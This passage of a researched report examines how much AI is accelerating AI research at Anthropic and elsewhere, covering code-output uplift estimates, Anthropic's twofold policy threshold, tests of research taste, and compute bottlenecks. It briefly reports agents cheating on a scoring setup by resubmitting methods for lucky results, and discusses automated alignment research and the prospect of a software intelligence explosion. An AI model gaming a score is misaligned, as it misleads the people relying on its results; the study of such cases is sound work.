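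Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than about a factor of two of the increase in code per person. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models don't seem to Kwa much wordier than older ones, so most of the later growth must have another cause. But he also notes that researchers who work fast enough may stop reading the code, and then nobody would notice it becoming bloated.

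Some of the new code may work well but contribute little to research. Kwa's model allows for this to some extent, because each additional line is worth less when code and other work are imperfect substitutes. He also suggests a minimum value for such code. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at building a minor tool, and they choose to spend an hour on it instead of writing important code by hand, that hour should be worth at least as much as an hour spent on the important code. Each line of the tool is therefore worth at least 1/25 as much as a line of important code.

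That argument assumes people spend their time sensibly, and they may not. Writing code with AI can be more fun than thinking through a difficult result, and METR's 2025 trial showed that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. Kwa expects poor use of time to become a bigger problem as AI makes coding faster, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

Evidence from outside Anthropic gives more reason for caution. Demirer and colleagues found a 17.3-fold increase in lines of code, which Kwa's simplest formula would convert to an uplift of 4.2, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. Software releases are not research results, but Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a similar bottleneck.

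Kwa says the conclusions are his own and that others at METR disagree. One of them is Nate Rush, who co-authored the 2025 trial. He finds it plausible that AI has doubled a single researcher's output but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. That gives an uplift of about 1.6 in Kwa's simplest model. Rush also questions which employees the average includes.

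Other omissions make the estimate too low. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, an uplift of 2.83 rises to 3.22. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Rush's objections leave a figure below 2 quite possible, particularly because the least certain inputs, the usefulness of the code and the share of time researchers used to spend coding, affect the estimate most.

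### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

In April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting fourfold gains, but the company described the acceleration in its AI progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It made this assessment in the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document released with the model, and added that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement.

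The two claims are compatible because faster researchers still share a limited amount of compute. To convert uplift into the speed of research progress, Kwa uses the same exponents as the Redwood Research estimate, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt: 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research progress 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5.

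Kwa compares 1.77 directly with Anthropic's doubling, but Redwood Research applied the exponents only to the two thirds of AI progress that it attributes to better methods. Including this step lowers 1.77 to about 1.5 and raises the uplift required for a doubling from 3.5 to 5.3. The table applies both conversions to the estimates above.

| Assumption about Anthropic's code | Researcher uplift | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in overall progress |
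|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.5 times as much real code (Rush) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.83 times as wordy, with uneven gains | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Uneven gains only | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| All lines equally useful | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| All lines equally useful, and other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.22 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

None of these cases reaches a doubling, and they use code output from the second quarter of 2026, after the period that the Mythos Preview card mostly describes. In the first quarter, output was 5.8 times the old level. In the simplest model, that gives an uplift of 2.4 and makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's statement that the speedup was "well short of" a doubling was therefore reasonable even if its researchers had become more than twice as productive.

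### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. The company's estimates have moved closer to that threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in a private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.

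METR read both versions of the report and calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

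The estimates in the company's next system cards were still below two. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. In November, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR's figure was higher than those in the cards partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

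Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. But METR's comparison starts in 2024 and 2025, when AI was already helping. If that earlier help made progress 1.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI, the total effect of AI is 1.1 times 1.8, or 1.98, which is almost a doubling. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold can therefore depend on small differences in the baseline. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the policy and the evidence show that it has.

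A factor of 1.8 would require a researcher uplift of about 2.9 by Kwa's conversion, or 4.2 if larger training runs account for a third of progress. The lower figure is close to Kwa's estimate for the spring, when Anthropic had weaker models. The higher one is hard to reconcile with it unless AI's help grew quickly over the summer, progress depends more on labour than Greenblatt assumed, or METR's figure is too high. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

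Anthropic has reasons to err in either direction. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and investors may value a company more if its AI speeds up its own research. But a figure above two would mean Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. METR's assessment is the best check on the company's claims so far, but it depends on internal data that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of it.

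### Data that would settle the size

Most of the uncertainty comes from a few quantities that AI companies could measure. Kwa asks for the share of time that researchers now spend coding, and for code output adjusted for wordiness and quality. The share of time should be fairly easy to collect and would show whether code can replace other work. If Anthropic's researchers still spend half of their time coding, the elasticity of substitution is about 1. If coding has fallen to a fifth of their time, code is a poor substitute and further coding gains will add little.

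Cunningham and colleagues list three larger unknowns. The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving inside the companies. A series of measurements from before and after coding agents arrived would show how much faster methods are advancing, without having to infer it from lines of code. The second is how companies divide their research spending among staff, data, compute for experiments and compute for running models that assist with research. Knowing this would help replace Greenblatt's judgement about the exponents with evidence. The third is what share of technical advances AI produces, which would help separate AI's contribution from the effects of hiring or larger budgets.

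The most detailed plan is in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, where Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures. Some track how far automation has gone, such as how researchers spend their time, how many researchers there are, how compute is distributed, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. Others would show whether people can still oversee the work, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. Chan and colleagues argue that companies should use several measures together because each has different weaknesses. A staff survey might show large gains, for example, while records of researchers' time show that they spend most of it correcting AI's mistakes.

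Companies would also need to describe research tasks in the same way before anyone could compare their figures. Epoch AI proposes a standard list of AI research tasks. Companies could ask staff how much AI helps with each one, or sort their records of AI use into categories such as writing code for experiments and deciding which experiment to run next. A single average would not show whether AI helps more with coding or with choosing experiments, and gains in each could affect progress very differently.

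Secrecy is probably a greater obstacle than the cost of measurement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed evidence from METR's report because explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress within weeks. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive figures only to auditors or governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

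## Tests of AI on open-ended research and research taste

Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift assumes that AI helps only with code. Researchers also need taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and interpreting the results. Sceptics argue that AI helps carry out research faster but people still choose what to work on, so human judgement will increasingly limit progress. Anthropic partly agrees. It says that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, though they still use compute, and that people remain better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

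If AI sped up everything except choosing research directions, Amdahl's law would limit the increase in output to at most threefold if choosing takes a third of a researcher's time, or twentyfold if it takes 5%. Anthropic puts the share below 10%. Either limit would rise if AI acquired some research taste, or if researchers could make up for poor choices by running more experiments.

### Tasks with a quick numerical score

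AI has improved fastest on research tasks where a computer can score each attempt within minutes. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

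Anthropic warns that these factors do not apply to real training, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple account of why that room matters. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, given time. AI agents pick faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then

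share of apples left = λ × *e*^(−*rH* − *sA*) + (1 − λ) × *e*^(−*rH*)

where *H* and *A* are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r* and *s* are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

The table uses invented values, with agents able to reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (*r* = 0.1, *s* = 1).

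| Budget | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone | Picked with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% | 89% |

Agents do much better than people on a small budget, match them at about 5 units, and then stop improving, even when run for twice as long. The best plan is to use the first 1.8 units on agents and the rest on people.

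The important result for forecasters is that agents give progress a one-time boost without changing its later rate. Once agents have made the easy improvements, each dollar spent on human researchers again achieves the same proportion of the remaining improvements as before. Progress stays above the old rate only if new models can keep making harder improvements. Cunningham and Shetty expect the separate boosts to blend into a fairly smooth line because companies release models so often. They leave out the help that AI gives human researchers, which could raise the rate itself.

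### Improving code that people have already optimised

The public NanoGPT contest is a good test of this pattern. Participants try to minimise the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they cut it from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) noted in April that AI agents had received credit for four recent records. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of these, which cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, as shallow improvements. By comparison, Muon, a training method that people devised during the contest and AI companies have since adopted, cut the time by 21%.

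In July, METR (2026) reported its own test, in which six models tried to improve the contest's 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. METR spent up to $10,000 per run, including computing. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed the code again. Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of these two models' ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

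METR also estimated the budget at which agents and people would achieve the same gain, which it calls the expenditure horizon. It concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement. This puts the horizon for Opus 4.8 at $3,300, or about 22 hours of human work. The figure is very sensitive to the cost of human labour. The horizon would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. All of these figures are far below the $250,000 or so of labour that METR estimates people have put into the contest.

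Cunningham and Shetty had roughly estimated that agents in the spring could do what takes a professional between a week and a month. METR's lower figure may partly reflect its starting point, since earlier agents had already found some of the easy improvements. Newer models also appear to do better. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, ranks 18 models on a version of the contest. On Prime Intellect's measure of progress, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 81.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 39.4%. However, Prime Intellect is not confident that the methods its agents found would work in training real models.

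### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure taste more directly. It searched records from January to March 2026 for sessions in which its researchers were using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

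The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. By April 2026, it preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. With only 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, but the increase is consistent with the results from other models in the series.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers went wrong, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. When Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, researchers would have to be about to go wrong in over two thirds of cases for Claude to have the better idea more than half the time. The second result also shows that the judge does not simply favour Claude.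 But nobody carried out Claude's suggestions, so we don't know whether the judge was right.

The test is therefore better evidence of improvement than of skill. It also covers small decisions within a project that a person has already chosen. A model could make these decisions well and still be poor at deciding whether the project is worth doing.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table has shifted away from the kind of data a model was built for.

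Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for computing to produce a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one bug in the surrounding software. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

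The failures came from poor judgement. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours because an early result looked positive. The other dropped all its initial ideas within fourteen hours after weak tests, then wrote a paper claiming that no detector of the intended kind could work. Both agents relied on small or artificial datasets and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither paper met the agents' own standard.

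The agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and their own reviewing agent never accepted a draft. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. AI may be better at recognising weak research than at fixing it. If its verdicts are reliable, developers could use them to train agents to do better research. This experiment can't show whether they are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

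The test may have been too harsh. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, with far more computing power. The team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. But the graders mainly objected to the choice of data and experiments, which extra time would not necessarily fix. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same failures recurred. Still, two projects are a very small sample, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

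### Replacing taste with search

Agents do much better on open-ended problems when researchers can measure progress with a score. In an Anthropic project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

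*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied a similar approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that bypass safety training. For each, five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes using a single chip, and shared the results. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

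For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had one attempt and could not learn from the results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflected luck.

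Chen and colleagues also tested taste more directly. They started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the final scores. All the agents still relied on human work, since they began by reading research that people had written and often stayed close to it. For flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one published approach. Still, the result suggests that agents can manage without a person choosing the direction when the goal is clear and each attempt takes few resources.

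Much safety research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks are too vague to check reliably, so both people and agents may overlook systematic errors and trust a wrong answer. Even when there is a score, agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky result.

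Real work at an AI company mixes problems of both kinds. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks done by OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention. Fortune treats those hours as the time the agents took, while eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* treats them as the time a person would have needed. Either way, agents finished a substantial minority of the successful tasks alone. However, the figure excludes failed tasks and does not distinguish a one-line correction from a complete change of plan. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

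### Whether more agents would help

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to prevent a runaway acceleration. He argues that agents are good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Most of the difficulty in refining a leading model is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging its other abilities.

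Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 every day. Agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so adding more produces more repetition. Finally, people will still decide which projects get the company's most expensive resources. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential. Since the ECI already rises along a roughly straight line, a forecast based on it could still be accurate even if he is right.

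Some results support Lambert. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in METR's contest, most of them combinations of a few settings, and Chen and colleagues' agents converged on familiar methods. But Chen and colleagues' agents also improved several measures at once, which Lambert considers a separate and harder skill. The scoring rule gave credit only to methods that improved every main test, and it disqualified any that clearly damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. In a longer experiment, agents reduced all ten unwanted behaviours together in larger models. This is still much simpler than refining a commercial model, but it weakens the claim that agents can improve only one measure at a time.

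In reply to the broader argument about taste, Anthropic says that taste may be an ordinary skill that models lack for a while and then learn, as they learned to explain jokes. The next-step results give this some support, although Kirgis and colleagues' agents still made basic errors of judgement. Anthropic also argues that most progress does not need much taste, because researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The pace therefore depends largely on how many experiments they can run and how quickly.

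The second reply depends on experiments being cheap. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an agent's. To find ten that work, the researcher runs about 50 experiments and the agent about 500. If each experiment takes half an hour on one chip at $3 an hour, the agent's extra 450 cost less than $700, so better taste saves little money. At the same hourly price, the extra experiments cost about $32 million if each takes a thousand chips for a day.

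This trade-off was visible even in METR's small contest. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, so a $10,000 run could use $7,000 or more of computing to find gains of 1% to 1.5%. The two human contributors METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One said that a lack of ideas, not compute, had held them back. METR thinks its setup was wasteful and that a better one would cost much less. But when compute is scarce, a researcher who can rule out bad experiments in advance is still valuable, however many agents are available to run them.

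### Which parts of AI research have sped up

There is good evidence that AI speeds up writing research code, repairing broken systems and running experiments that someone has specified. Even Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team was sceptical, found that agents could do this work almost unaided. There is also good evidence that AI speeds up work on anything with a score that is reliable and easy to obtain, including some of the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Those gains may be small, however, where people have already searched hard for improvements.

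There is little good evidence that AI can choose worthwhile questions, rescue a failing project, or improve pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to struggle to improve pretraining because finding out whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on pursuing well-defined targets. Anthropic believes that most of this progress comes from incremental work, and that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. If so, a lack of research taste in AI systems would affect a ten-year forecast much more than a two-year one, because two years of progress may not require any such idea.

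## Whether a shortage of computing power would cancel the gain

If the pace of AI research depends mainly on how many experiments a company can run, as Anthropic argues, then compute may limit it more than research taste does. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and its researchers think of 120 worth running. If AI raises the number of ideas to 480, the company can still run only 100. The extra ideas help only if the company can pick out the best of them, use less compute per experiment, or learn more from each result.

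AI systems that do research need chips to run, in addition to the chips their experiments use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of compute therefore has to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

### Where research compute goes

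AI companies use most of their research and development compute for exploration. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs of models it released. OpenAI spent the rest on experiments of various sizes, generating training data, and training models it never released. The estimate is imprecise because it combines press reports of OpenAI's spending with rough costs for each model. For GPT-4.5, for example, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of between 40,000 and 100,000 chips.

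Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending.

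Given this split, a company can't relieve a shortage much by cutting back on final runs. If OpenAI had cancelled all of them in 2024, it would have had only about a ninth more compute for everything else.

### Estimating whether labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, which Kwa applied to code and other research work, can also measure how easily research labour can replace compute. If it is below 1, the amount of compute available puts an upper limit on research output, no matter how much labour AI adds.

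Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

where *F* is research effort and θ is a scaling factor. The exponent φ determines whether improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. Research effort combines research compute, *K*, with labour, *L*:

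*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies respond to prices. They assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute that gives it the research effort it wants. If *H* is the number of staff, *w* their wage and *r* the price of compute, this implies

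ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company doubles its compute per employee if σ is 1, quadruples it if σ is 2, and barely changes it if σ is close to 0. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by a larger factor than relative prices changed. Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58, which implies that labour is a good substitute for compute.

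However, the compute needed for a useful experiment may have grown as well. A test that was informative about the largest models of 2018 might reveal little about models thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a "frontier experiments" version of the model, which replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute

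The factor *x* allows for learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from tests a thousandth the size of a full training run, *x* is 1,000. The equation for estimating σ then has an extra term for training compute, *T*:

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + (1 − σ) ln *T* + a constant

This version gives a σ of −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

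The answers differ so much because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became cheaper per unit, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a good substitute gets cheaper. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so fast, and companies spent a growing share on those too, as buyers do when something they can't replace gets more expensive.

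### Why the data cannot decide

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. Many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and they had to guess which chips each company used.

The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two categories. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not change. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the frontier version's, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The frontier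 version also uses the same training compute figures on both sides of the equation, which makes the fit look closer than it is, and errors in those figures would tend to push the estimated elasticity down.

The estimate of 2.58 also depends heavily on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and the margin of error then includes 1. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. The frontier version gives values near or below zero in every check. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right, and Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

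Experiments inside AI companies could provide better evidence. Anson Ho and Whitfill argued for such experiments in general terms in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which a company would randomly give its research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. A still cheaper option would be to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, compute would not be a serious bottleneck.

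### What ten times the labour would achieve

The table shows what each estimate implies if research labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. It gives labour and compute equal weight and assumes no waste from working in parallel. The last column uses Redwood Research's guess that better methods account for two thirds of AI progress.

| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Research effort | Overall AI progress |
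|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier experiments | about 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| Raw compute, different compute prices | 0.89 | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |
| Intermediate case | 1 | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Raw compute, 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |
| Raw compute, main estimate | 2.58 | 4.6 times | 3.4 times |

An index that would otherwise rise by 15 points a year would still rise by 15 in the first row and by 51 in the last. These figures assume a tenfold increase, which is well above present estimates of researcher uplift. With Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, research effort would be 1.6 to 1.7 times as high in every row except the first. Unless the elasticity is close to zero, its exact value therefore makes little difference to a forecast for the next year or two.

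The weight on labour may matter as much, as it did in Redwood Research's estimate. Ho and Whitfill put it at about 0.67 for OpenAI, which gives 4.7 times the effort when the elasticity is 1. If companies choose their inputs efficiently, the weight should equal labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. A weight of one third gives only 2.2 times the effort.

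Whitfill and Wu asked whether algorithms could improve explosively with no additional hardware. In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules this out unless φ is above 1, meaning that better algorithms make further proportional gains easier to find. They consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have started the explosion. But AI's help can push progress above a trend, and so make a forecast somewhat too low, without causing an explosion.

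### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect compute to be a bottleneck often use elasticities from other industries, such as an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson worked out the implications in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. Assuming compute stays fixed, the table shows the maximum speed of AI software progress with unlimited labour, and the gain from tenfold labour, for several elasticities.

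| Elasticity | Gain from tenfold labour | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 2.9 times | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 3.0 times | 1,024 times |

Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, and even one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. With unlimited skilled labour, a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and make all its software more efficient. A washing machine factory has no comparable way to get more from its equipment. He therefore thinks the elasticity in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so that compute would hardly restrict the early stages of an acceleration but could restrict the later ones.

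He also doubts that estimates from other industries apply. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase research labour a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not more capable ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and the median answer was six times.

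Better algorithms can also increase the number of experiments a company can run. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can test twice as many such models on the same chips. But this doesn't fully answer Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, because the same improvement also makes the company's largest models more capable. The number of experiments it can run near the frontier therefore stays the same.

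Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. He adds that near-frontier experiments have already become scarcer, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. Even with compute bottlenecks, he puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines a software explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year, without more hardware.

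### Methods that work best at large scale

Davidson's historical argument assumes that steady algorithmic progress reflects a steady supply of new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much of that progress came from using a few older ideas with more compute.

Language model training became an estimated 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, researchers later removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

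Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the earlier design that transformers replaced, at different scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly low standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolated this widening gap and estimated that switching to transformers was equivalent to having 77 times as much compute at the training budgets of 2017, and 352 times as much at those of 2023.

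Chinchilla scaling, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. Apart from this rule and the switch to transformers, the improvements counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6. The total gain was a factor of about 3,360, and those two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, algorithmic progress would slow when compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling algorithmic quality alone leaves it at 10,000, doubling compute alone raises it to 20,000, and doubling both raises it to 40,000. Under this formula, AI researchers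 could invent better algorithms for years with no effect on capability until their company bought more chips.

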